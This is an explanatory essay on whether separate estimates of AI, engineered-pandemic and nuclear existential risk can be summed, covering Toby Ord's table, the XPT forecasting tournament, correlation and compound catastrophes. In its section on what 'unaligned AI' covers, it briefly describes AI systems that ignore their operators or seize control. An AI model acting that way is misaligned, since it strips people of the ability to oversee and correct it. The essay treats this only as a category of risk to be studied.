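# Can AI, biological and nuclear catastrophic risks be estimated separately and added together?

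## What it means to add the risks, and how Toby Ord combined them

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, as well as a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover. Researchers usually study artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war separately. Some estimate a probability for each, and a few also estimate a total. The best-known total comes from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Whether separate estimates can produce a sound total depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how much the dangers increase one another.

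More often the three risks appear together without numbers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement, quoted in CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls preventing extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories were setting priorities, and their statement can't be used to add the three risks or even rank them.

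CAIS's own researchers do not treat AI and pandemics as separate risks, although the wording suggests that they are. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. Its first example of malicious use is bioterrorism, in which someone uses an AI system to help design or make a pathogen. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord puts the same disaster under pandemics. He reasons that biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories, and that language models speed this up without changing the kind of danger.

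Either way of classifying a mixed disaster is defensible, but every figure in a total must follow the same attribution rule, the convention that settles which cause such a disaster counts under. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chance of losing control to AI is 10%, the chance of a ruinous pandemic made without AI is 2%, and the chance of one made with AI is 1%, with no overlap. The CAIS classification gives 11% for AI and 2% for pandemics, while Ord's gives 10% for AI and 3% for pandemics. Both total 13%. Adding the AI figure from a CAIS-style estimate to the pandemic figure from an Ord-style one gives 14%, because the AI-made pandemic is counted twice. The opposite combination gives 12%, because the AI-made pandemic is left out.

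### The arithmetic

For any two events, the chance that at least one happens is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both do:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is the hard one to estimate. Ord's 2020 figures for the next hundred years are 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. If at most one of the three can happen, the last term is zero and adding the figures gives the exact total, 13.4%. If they are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't change the chances of the others, the chances of surviving each one multiply, and the total is 1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.999), or 13.1%. If they overlap completely, so that the smaller risks only happen when the AI catastrophe also does, the total is the largest figure, 10%.

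The total cannot exceed 13.4% while those three figures stay fixed, however the risks depend on one another. Each way the next hundred years could bring catastrophe has its own probability, which the true total includes once but the sum includes once for every cause it falls under. The sum is therefore an upper limit if the separate estimates are right and every route to catastrophe falls under at least one of them.

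Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that an existential catastrophe happens at the moment humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. On that view, only the first cause can destroy that potential, so two existential catastrophes can't both happen. If "1 in 10 for AI" means the chance that AI causes the catastrophe before anything else does, the events are mutually exclusive by definition and the sum is exact. If it means the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in the absence of other risks, the risks overlap and the sum is slightly too high. With Ord's three figures, and assuming independence, the totals under the two readings differ by about a third of a percentage point.

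Adding the separate estimates does not understate the total risk, though a common objection is that it must, because AI makes pandemics more likely. Each estimate is the overall probability of catastrophe from one cause, averaged over everything else that might happen, including progress in AI. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems come to give real help to people making pathogens, and that the chance of a ruinous engineered pandemic is 6% if they do and 0.67% if they don't. The average is 3.3%, which is Ord's 1 in 30. That figure already includes the added risk from AI, so adding more for "interaction" would count it twice.

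The objection does apply to an estimator who arrived at 1 in 30 by imagining a world without such AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI assistants could give the necessary skills to orders of magnitude more people, and they think the risk grows in proportion. Anyone who believes this but left it out of their pandemic estimate should raise that estimate, but doesn't need to change how the risks are added.

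The condition about covering every route is easier to break. A nuclear war might wreck the governments and laboratories that would have contained an engineered virus, and the war and the virus together might then cause a catastrophe that neither would have caused alone. If the nuclear estimator counts only wars that are ruinous by themselves, and the pandemic estimator assumes working hospitals, neither figure includes this case. The sum is then too low to be an upper limit on the total risk.

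### Ord's table

Ord estimates the individual risks in *The Precipice* and combines them in chapter 6. The rows below come from Aird's (2020) database of risk estimates, except the stellar explosion figure, which comes from the interview by Wiblin and colleagues. All the estimates are for existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
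| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
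| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Ord's total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

The top four rows account for nearly all of the total. If the risk from nuclear war were three times Ord's estimate, the total would rise by 0.2 percentage points.

Wiblin, reading the table aloud to Ord, described the 1 in 6 as what you get by adding the rows. Ord let that pass and called the total a best guess. In fact the rows add to 19.0%, and if the risks are independent they combine to 17.8%. (Both numbers are simple arithmetic on the rows; the only total that belongs to Ord is the 1 in 6.)

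Ord did not think the risks were independent. In *The Precipice*, he tells readers to "expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks" (p. 174, according to the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*). According to the same notes, he recommends starting with the assumption that the risks are independent, then checking how the result changes if they are fully correlated or fully anti-correlated. For the whole table, the total risk is 17.8% if the risks are independent, 10% if they are fully correlated and 19.0% if they are fully anti-correlated.

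Ord's total of 16.7% is about one percentage point below the 17.8% that independence would give. Mild positive correlation between the risks would produce a gap like this, but the estimates are too coarse to show whether Ord assumed any. A risk of 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Ord said in 2024 that the estimates for the main risks were "rounded off (usually to the nearest factor of 10)", and the table's caption in the book warns that each one "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Applying that factor to the AI estimate alone gives a sum of the rows anywhere from 12% to 39%.

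Some readers think even the factor of 3 is too confident. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird argues that for most existential risks, even someone who has worked on the question for a long time may be unsure of the right order of magnitude. That seems fair for AI and engineered pandemics, which have no past catastrophes to count. This uncertainty affects the total more than how the rows combine.

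### What the figures assume

Ord's figures also include a guess about how humanity will behave. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the total risk would be about 1 in 3 if people went on mostly ignoring these dangers. The published total of 1 in 6 is lower because Ord expects near misses and visible progress in the technology to frighten people into acting. Ord named AI and engineered pandemics as the two areas where this would happen.

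That expectation is itself a source of correlation, since a world that heeds warnings about one technology would probably heed them about the other. A made-up case illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose there is an even chance of a careless world, with an 18% risk from AI and 6% from engineered pandemics, and a careful one, with 2% and 0.67%. The averages are Ord's 10% and 3.3%. Within each world the two risks are independent, but both are nine times higher in the careless world. The total risk is 12.8%, compared with 13.0% if the risks were fully independent. This very strong shared cause therefore lowers the total by about a fifth of a point. The combined figure doesn't show that the total risk is 23% in the careless world and 2.7% in the careful one.

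A more awkward problem is what the largest row covers. Aird's essay separates five things that "unaligned AI" could mean:

- an AI system that does not even try to follow its operators' instructions or values;
- one that tries, and makes a catastrophic mistake;
- one that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- one that pursues what people believe they value and misses what they really value, or ought to;
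- systems that do their jobs as intended and destabilise something else along the way, nuclear strategy for example.

Ord concentrates in his chapter on AI seizing control. He mentions several of the others as further threats but doesn't say whether the 1 in 10 includes them. In the interview, he breaks the figure down into a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then fail to stay in charge of their future. The figure therefore seems to cover loss of control and little else.

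This raises the attribution problem again for anyone adding the rows. If the AI row includes destabilised nuclear strategy, a war caused by that instability may be counted under both AI and nuclear war. If the row covers only loss of control, a dictator who uses obedient AI to lock in permanent rule has to be counted elsewhere, perhaps under "other human-made risks", where Ord puts dystopian scenarios. Aird leans towards thinking that at least the first four meanings each carry substantial risk. If that is right, and Ord meant only the first, the table and its 1 in 6 total leave out a good deal of risk.

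Most people who use such totals assume, without comment, that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. The entry *Total existential risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives the usual defence: extinction and permanent collapse differ in value far less than either differs from a future in which humanity flourishes, so only the probabilities need comparing. The entry allows two exceptions. A future of enormous suffering would be much worse than an empty one. AI could also help humanity reach its potential, a point the entry credits to Ord, so a measure that records only the danger makes AI look worse than it is. These exceptions affect how much anyone should care about one risk relative to another, but not the probability of catastrophe.

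### Why the rule matters for priorities

If two independent risks are 90% and 10%, the chance that at least one happens is 91%. Removing the larger risk lowers the total to 10%, a drop of 81 percentage points, while removing the smaller lowers it to 90%, a drop of 1 point. The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller, but removing it lowers the total 81 times as much, because saving humanity from the 10% risk does little good if the 90% risk remains.

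Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people grasp this. They first worked out the best way to divide a budget among independent risks when the aim is to survive all of them, which means maximising the product of the survival chances. To set priorities, they divide the current chance of surviving each risk by how much the whole budget could raise that chance. The lower the result, the higher the risk's priority for funding. In one of their examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% of 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% gives a 3.2% chance (4% of 80%).

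They then asked Americans, recruited online, to imagine heading an organisation and dividing $100 million among three independent risks. Each person solved six problems from a pool of 120, and the analysis covers the 2,072 people who passed an attention check. Participants rightly favoured the risks that money could reduce most. But they spread the money too evenly, and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Rewording the problem in terms of survival did not help, and neither did showing the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of survival. Elga and colleagues suggest letting decision-makers choose between whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk.

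The finding is about laypeople and stylised problems, in which survival chances ranged from 1% to 99% and spending had no diminishing returns. Most published estimates of existential risk imply survival chances at the high end of that range, where the effect is smaller. When a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum raised this, Elga agreed and noted that Ord makes the same point about small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. By Elga's calculation, if the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, raising the first slightly does only 10% more good than raising the second by the same amount.

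The same is true of Ord's own figures. If AI risk is 10%, engineered pandemic risk is 3.3%, and the two are independent, removing the AI risk cuts the total by 9.7 percentage points and removing the pandemic risk cuts it by 3.0. The first reduction is about 3.2 times the second, close to the ratio of 3 between the estimates themselves. When risks are this small, a planner can compare the estimates directly with almost no loss of accuracy.

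That holds only under independence or near-independence. Suppose instead that the risks overlap completely, so that AI would ruin every century that an engineered pandemic would. Removing the pandemic risk alone would then leave the total at 10%. If the two risks exclude each other, removing the pandemic risk lowers the total by the full 3.3 points. Uncertainty about dependence therefore moves the total only between 10% and 13.3%, but it moves the value of preventing engineered pandemics between nothing and the whole of Ord's estimate.

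## The case for estimating each risk separately

Researchers have practical reasons to estimate AI, pandemic and nuclear risk one at a time, even if the risks depend on one another. Each risk involves different kinds of evidence and different experts. Epidemiologists can adapt models of past influenza pandemics, and nuclear war researchers can study near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. AI has no comparable record. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, and every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion. Anyone estimating the total directly would have to weigh all this evidence at once, which few people could do well.

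Separate figures are also easier to revise. Beard and colleagues describe Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel's procedure, in which the estimator divides the overall risk into mutually exclusive threats and judges how likely each one is to occur and to prove existential. When new evidence about one threat arrives, the estimator changes only that threat's figure. A critic can also accept the nuclear figure and reject the one for AI. In 2020, Beard and colleagues thought nobody in the field had applied the procedure well.

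Setting priorities also requires separate estimates. Someone choosing between pandemic preparedness and AI safety can't tell from a total of 1 in 6 which risk is larger. A commenter on Michael Aird's post *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) objected that even separate estimates don't bear directly on decisions. They argued that a 5% estimate already takes into account whatever people will do about the risk, so it doesn't show what more effort would achieve. Aird largely agreed, but said his decisions would still depend on whether AI was 100 times as risky as engineered pandemics or the reverse.

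### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) offers a way to compare estimates of separate risks with an estimate of the total. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June through October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams, with prizes for persuasive explanations. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so on the long-range questions FRI rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

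FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of people within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters' medians below come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI; the sums are simple arithmetic.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
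| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Sum of the rows** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
| **Superforecasters' stated total** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

The ranking depends on the threshold. Nuclear weapons are rated nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is rated five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The participants' priorities also didn't depend only on these probabilities. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar explains the difference by saying they thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the margin.

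### Why the parts fall short of the total

FRI asked forecasters for the total risk in a separate question. Their answer was about one percentage point above the sum of the individual risks for catastrophe, and more than twice the sum for extinction. A sum of separate estimates can miss danger from combinations of causes, but these figures can't show that the forecasters gave higher totals for that reason.

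The median estimates for separate risks may not add up to the median estimate for the total, even when no forecaster believes the risks interact. Suppose three forecasters each give one risk 6% and the other two 1%, but each chooses a different risk for the 6%. Each forecaster's total is 8%, but the median for each risk is 1%, so the medians sum to 3%. Means would add correctly here. Medians are certain to add only in special cases, such as when the forecasters fall in the same order, from least to most worried, on every risk. Real estimates can be very skewed. Aird records that in July 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1% and a mean of 8%.

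The total also covers causes without a row, such as climate change, nanotechnology and technologies that nobody has thought of. The pathogen rows come from a separate survey, which FRI ran before and after the tournament with no debate or written reasons, because it feared that written discussion of engineered pandemics might give dangerous people ideas. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with FRI, reports that 73 superforecasters completed the final survey, while 88 answered the AI questions.

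The comparison is worse for the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the biorisk specialists put the chance of extinction from pathogens at about 1%. The AI figure comes from 29 people and the pathogen figure from seven others, so their sum of 4% may not be the opinion of anyone in either group. This is a drawback of dividing the work by field. If people who study AI are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study disease, the sum will reflect that difference as well as the risks themselves.

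FRI also found that participants who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high. This correlation between opinions doesn't show that one catastrophe would cause another. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, FRI's research director suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how much they trust regulators to respond well.

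The risks are still somewhat dependent for someone who doesn't know which forecaster to believe. Suppose a pessimist gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and 5% of a nuclear one, an optimist gives 1% and 0.5%, and both think the two events are independent. A reader who trusts them equally starts with a nuclear risk of 2.75%. If an AI catastrophe then happens, the reader should raise that figure to 4.6% because the pessimist was probably right, even though the AI catastrophe didn't itself make a nuclear catastrophe more likely.

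The answer format may matter more than any of this. In FRI's survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts and superforecasters.

### How well the forecasts can be checked

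The tournament's figures are out of date, because forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how they would have revised them. The superforecasters who answered it had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour in all kinds of work, arrives by 2070, they raised their estimate to 1%. The AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Anyone who now regards AGI by 2070 as nearly certain has reason to use the higher figure from whichever group they trust. They can keep their nuclear estimate unchanged only if they think AGI would not affect nuclear risk.

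It is harder to find out who was right. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters are significantly less successful at forecasting more than 12 months ahead. FRI rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers, but this can't replace checking forecasts against outcomes. The superforecasters who predicted those answers best gave even lower figures, with a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI. Karger and colleagues report that four months of argument hardly changed either side's views.

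FRI then brought together 22 people with extreme views on AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. FRI looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best question could be expected to close about one percentage point of the gap, Karger told Rodriguez. So forecasters can check separate estimates one at a time for asteroids, but can mostly only hope to do so for AI.

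### Starting from the total

Metaculus instead starts with the total risk. It asks for the chance that a global catastrophe kills at least 10% of people by 2100 and, if one does, the chance that each candidate cause was responsible. Multiplying the two gives a figure for each cause. In the comparison that Hadshar published after the XPT, Metaculus users put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 3.99%, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure.

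If the causes are exclusive and their shares come to 100%, the parts must add to the total, but a forecaster can't revise one share alone. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 4% from AI and 3% from nuclear war. News that doubles the AI risk and changes nothing else should raise the total to 14% and cut the nuclear share from 30% to 21%. A forecaster who updates only the AI share will get the total and the nuclear share wrong. Like Ord's table, the method also needs a rule for attributing catastrophes to causes. And as Beard and colleagues point out, Metaculus can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

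### Collecting other people's estimates

Aird built the database so that people would not rely on a single source. For years that source was an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. Aird had often seen its results quoted, though by Beard and colleagues' count only 13 people took part, and expected Ord's figures to be used the same way. Like the XPT, the survey reported medians, and its estimates for separate risks add to less than its stated total. The estimated chances of extinction by 2100 were 5% for AI, 5% for nanotechnology weapons, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. With the smaller estimates for nanotechnology accidents, natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism, these add to 13.6%, while the stated total was 19%.

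Adding estimates for different causes from different authors would be a mistake, because the estimates may measure different outcomes. Ord's 10% for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, which could be a permanent dystopia with billions of people alive. The 2008 survey's 1% for nuclear war is the chance of extinction by 2100. Their sum, 11%, is not the probability of any event that either source describes. Definitions of a global catastrophe also vary widely. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, cites one threshold of 10 million deaths and another of 10% of the world's population, which is about 80 times as many.

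*Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a set of slides on collections of such estimates, lists mixing time horizons and outcomes as a common error. It proposes converting the estimates to common terms and stating the assumptions. One copy of Aird's database shows how little this can achieve. Someone converted eight estimates of total risk into a risk per century, assuming that the danger is the same every year, and averaged them. The mean is 18.2%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. But one of the eight is the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that our civilisation has no better than even odds of lasting the century, which isn't about extinction. Without it the mean is 13.5%. Aird also warns that many estimators had seen one another's figures, so the eight estimates aren't independent.

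In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) raised a different worry about lists like these. When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, the highest is probably at the top partly because it was overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Titotal simulated a researcher who estimates the risk from each of 100 threats. Most of the true risks are close to 1 in 10 million, and a few are much larger. About two-thirds of the researcher's estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The highest estimate was typically more than 50,000 times too high, or about 1,000 times too high with ten threats.

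The effect is real, but its size depends on the assumptions. Titotal concedes that nobody can check them, and says the assumed spread of true risks is the most likely flaw. The curse would be weaker if the estimates shared errors. It would also be weaker if the estimator were cautious, because someone who starts from a low probability of extinction and moves only as far as the evidence justifies has already corrected for it. Titotal shows that a ranking deserves little trust when the errors are larger than the differences between the risks.

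Adding estimates worsens a related problem, which arises even when the risks aren't ranked. Suppose a true risk is 0.01%, and an estimator is equally likely to overstate or understate it by a factor of 100. The estimate is either 1% or 0.0001%, which average about 0.5%, fifty times the true risk. Such errors don't cancel when estimates are added, because an overestimate is much further from the true risk than an underestimate.

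### Methods that can represent dependence

Beard and colleagues judged ten methods by four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. No method did well on all four. They rated individual opinion high for accessibility but very low for handling uncertainty. Extrapolation from past events did little better. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues' sharpest criticism is that researchers keep citing weak estimates when sounder ones exist. For example, researchers still cite an old figure for supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists think is too pessimistic.

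Two of the methods estimate a risk from its causes. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the failures that could produce it, each with its own probability. Analysts have used fault trees for accidental nuclear war and for AI. A Bayesian network uses conditional probabilities instead of gates, so one condition can affect several outcomes. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks above fault trees for rigour and for handling uncertainty, largely because networks can represent dependence and common causes. When they wrote, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

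Separate estimates can leave out a cause that two risks share, as a small network shows. In FRI's group of 22, the worried forecasters said a war between major powers by 2030 would dramatically change their estimate of AI risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a war has a 20% chance of happening and affects both nuclear and AI risk as follows.

| | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
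| If there is a great power war | 10% | 8% |
| If there is not | 0.5% | 3% |
| **Separate estimate** | **2.4%** | **4%** |

If the two catastrophes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is 6.2%. Using only the bottom row and assuming full independence gives 6.3%, so the network hardly improves the total. But the network also shows that halving the chance of war would cut the total to 4.9%, which can't be calculated from the bottom row alone.

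The obstacle is the number of judgements. An outcome that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 conditional probabilities, and for AI all of them would be opinions. Beard and colleagues warn that when evidence is sparse, the modeller's starting assumptions can drive the result. A conditional tree takes less work. Forecasters estimate the chance of a few nearer-term events, then the chance of catastrophe with and without each of them. FRI's questions about a great power war were a step towards this approach.

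In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the review. He found that easier methods tend to give worse results, so better estimates will take more effort. He also argued that analysts should begin from the decision, because only some decisions need a probability. For example, a cheap safeguard with no drawbacks is worth having whether the risk is 0.1% or 3%. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease but thought the field could readily improve on both. According to their review, for example, one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improves people's forecasts. They added that the purpose of an estimate affects which claims about probability are appropriate.

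Baum's point about severity bears most directly on adding the risks. He splits the probability that an event causes existential catastrophe into two factors, the chance that the event happens and the chance that, if it does, the harm is at least as bad as the collapse of civilisation. Specialists in each field are well placed to estimate the first, since nuclear analysts know about wars and virologists about viruses. The second depends on whether survivors can feed themselves and rebuild, which neither group can judge alone. It also depends on what else is going wrong at the time, and Baum lists simultaneous catastrophes among the complications.

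## The case that the risks cannot be separated

Critics of separate estimates often conflate three claims. The risks may share causes, so that the same conditions make both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one more likely. One catastrophe may trigger another or make it worse. And some disasters may happen only when several causes coincide, so no row of a table like Ord's would include them. Shared causes and triggering make the risks dependent, but if each separate estimate allows for them, the sum of the rows is still an upper limit on the total. Disasters that need several causes can make the total higher than the sum.

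Several of the critics have worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In a report on the centre's website, Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues argue that small shocks can spread across a highly connected world, and that slow stresses can weaken its ability to withstand a catastrophe.

### Shared causes and shared weaknesses

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides every catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails (such as the food supply), a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. Risks that look unrelated can share one of these parts. An asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war begin differently, but each could block sunlight for years and cause mass starvation. Research into growing food without much sunlight may not seem worth funding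 to someone who studies only one of these risks, but it looks better when its benefits against all three are counted. Avin and colleagues add that helping against several risks doesn't by itself make a policy a priority, since its cost and effectiveness matter too.

An asteroid impact doesn't make nuclear war more likely, so the two events are independent. But whether either one becomes an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether the survivors can eat. A lack of food reserves raises both existential risks, so those risks are not independent.

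CSER researchers call an asteroid or a war a hazard, and a lack of food reserves a vulnerability. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that early research concentrated on hazards and neglected both vulnerability and amplification, in which a shock does far more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and held up billions of dollars' worth of trade. Trade makes small shortages rarer, because a country with a bad harvest can buy food elsewhere, but it can also let a large failure spread. An estimate of nuclear risk therefore depends partly on food and trade, and it can change while the number of warheads stays the same.

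### Risk factors and great power war

Ord uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe but usually isn't one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, include anything that weakens people's ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers. It might not end civilisation, but it could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund worse ones. The danger may begin before any fighting. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* examines how tension between the powers affects total existential risk, and treats the likelihood of all-out war as a separate question.

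In *The Precipice*, Ord attributes about a tenth of all existential risk over the next hundred years to great power war. A tenth of his total of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the 0.1% in the nuclear row.

Adding a 1.7% row for great power war to Ord's table would be a mistake, because the other rows already include it. For example, if a war would make governments rush out AI systems that they can't control, the possibility of war has already raised the 10% for AI. The 1.7 points are how far the total would fall, from 16.7% to 15.0%, if the great powers were certain to stay at peace. The nuclear row is only 0.1%, so at least 1.6 of those points must come from other rows, such as AI and engineered pandemics.

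The contributions of different risk factors also can't safely be added together. Suppose 2 points of the total risk come from disasters that need both a great power war and a breakdown of trust in governments. Preventing the war would remove all 2 points, and so would preserving trust. Adding the two factors' contributions would therefore give 4 points, because it counts the same 2 points twice.

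*Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess of 0.05% to 2% for the chance of an existential catastrophe *directly* due to war in the next century. This estimate could replace the nuclear row in the table and would also cover wars fought with other weapons, though the estimator would need a rule for counting a war in which one side releases an engineered virus. Ord's 1.7 points fall within the same range but consist mostly of indirect effects, so the two figures are not competing estimates of the same risk.

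AI may be a risk factor too. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that current and near-term systems can raise existential risk even if nobody builds AGI. In one of their examples, states that race to lead in AI cooperate less, neglect safety and become more likely to fight. If that is right, some of the danger from AI is counted in the nuclear and pandemic rows, and a low figure in the AI row wouldn't show that AI matters little. But they deliberately say little about how AI could help people deal with these dangers, so their argument can't show that AI's overall effect is harmful.

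### When one catastrophe follows another

Adding the risks together works fairly well when one catastrophe simply triggers another. If the losing side in a nuclear war releases an engineered virus that ends civilisation, an attribution rule determines which risk the case counts towards, as it does for a pandemic made with AI.

A sequence in which neither disaster would be fatal alone is harder to assign to a single risk. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) describe one in *Double Catastrophe*. In their scenario, governments respond to global warming by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which could cost as little as several billion dollars a year. The particles fall out within about five years, so governments have to keep replacing them. If the injections stopped, temperatures could rise by about 2°C per decade, which they estimate is ten times the current rate. This gives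 governments a strong incentive to continue, so a stoppage is unlikely while they still function. But a pandemic or a nuclear war could cause a collapse that leaves nobody able to continue the injections. The survivors would then face very rapid warming when they were least able to cope with it. Baum and colleagues think the plausible worst cases include human extinction.

Separate risk estimates could easily all omit this disaster. A pandemic specialist may expect the survivors of the collapse to recover, while a climate specialist may assume that the injections continue, and both could be right about their own risk taken alone. Baum and colleagues find that the decision to start the injections depends on whether this sequence or climate change alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe. Climate planners can't determine that without an estimate of how likely pandemics and nuclear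 wars are to cause a collapse.

Interactions between risks can sometimes reduce the harm. Baum and colleagues mention a nuclear winter that arrives during intense global warming and leaves the average temperature more moderate than either would alone. Anyone who raises the total to account for interactions assumes that the harmful ones outweigh the helpful ones. That seems likely, but it's a judgement that needs an argument.

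### Disasters that need several causes

Deogin (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, describes a deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, and the cuts combine with climate change to cause famines across the world. Only the combination brings collapse and extinction. Deogin asks which of the two is then the "direct" risk, and takes the lack of a good answer as evidence against dividing the danger into separate risks. The example does not support so broad a conclusion, because an estimator who thinks the combination is likely enough to matter can list it as a separate risk.

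How much probability to assign to such a row is a separate question. *Extinction of the human species*, a review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, makes a serious case for considering combinations. Many threats could cause a global catastrophe but probably couldn't kill everyone by themselves, and a world recovering from nuclear war might lack the resources to deflect an asteroid. Past mass extinctions provide precedents. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit an environment already stressed by enormous volcanic eruptions. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that wiping out the whole species is "a very high bar", even if several threats strike together. The precedents are also weaker than they look, since some of the earlier stresses built up over thousands of years, and the animals that died out couldn't store food or develop vaccines.

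The concession covers only extinction, and combinations could matter more for permanent collapse. For instance, survivors might be unable to industrialise again because earlier generations had burned most of the easily reached fossil fuel. Combinations can also produce a global catastrophe simply by adding up deaths, because the XPT set the threshold at 10% of people dying within five years. Two disasters that each killed 6% in the same five years would together pass it, although neither would alone.

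### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

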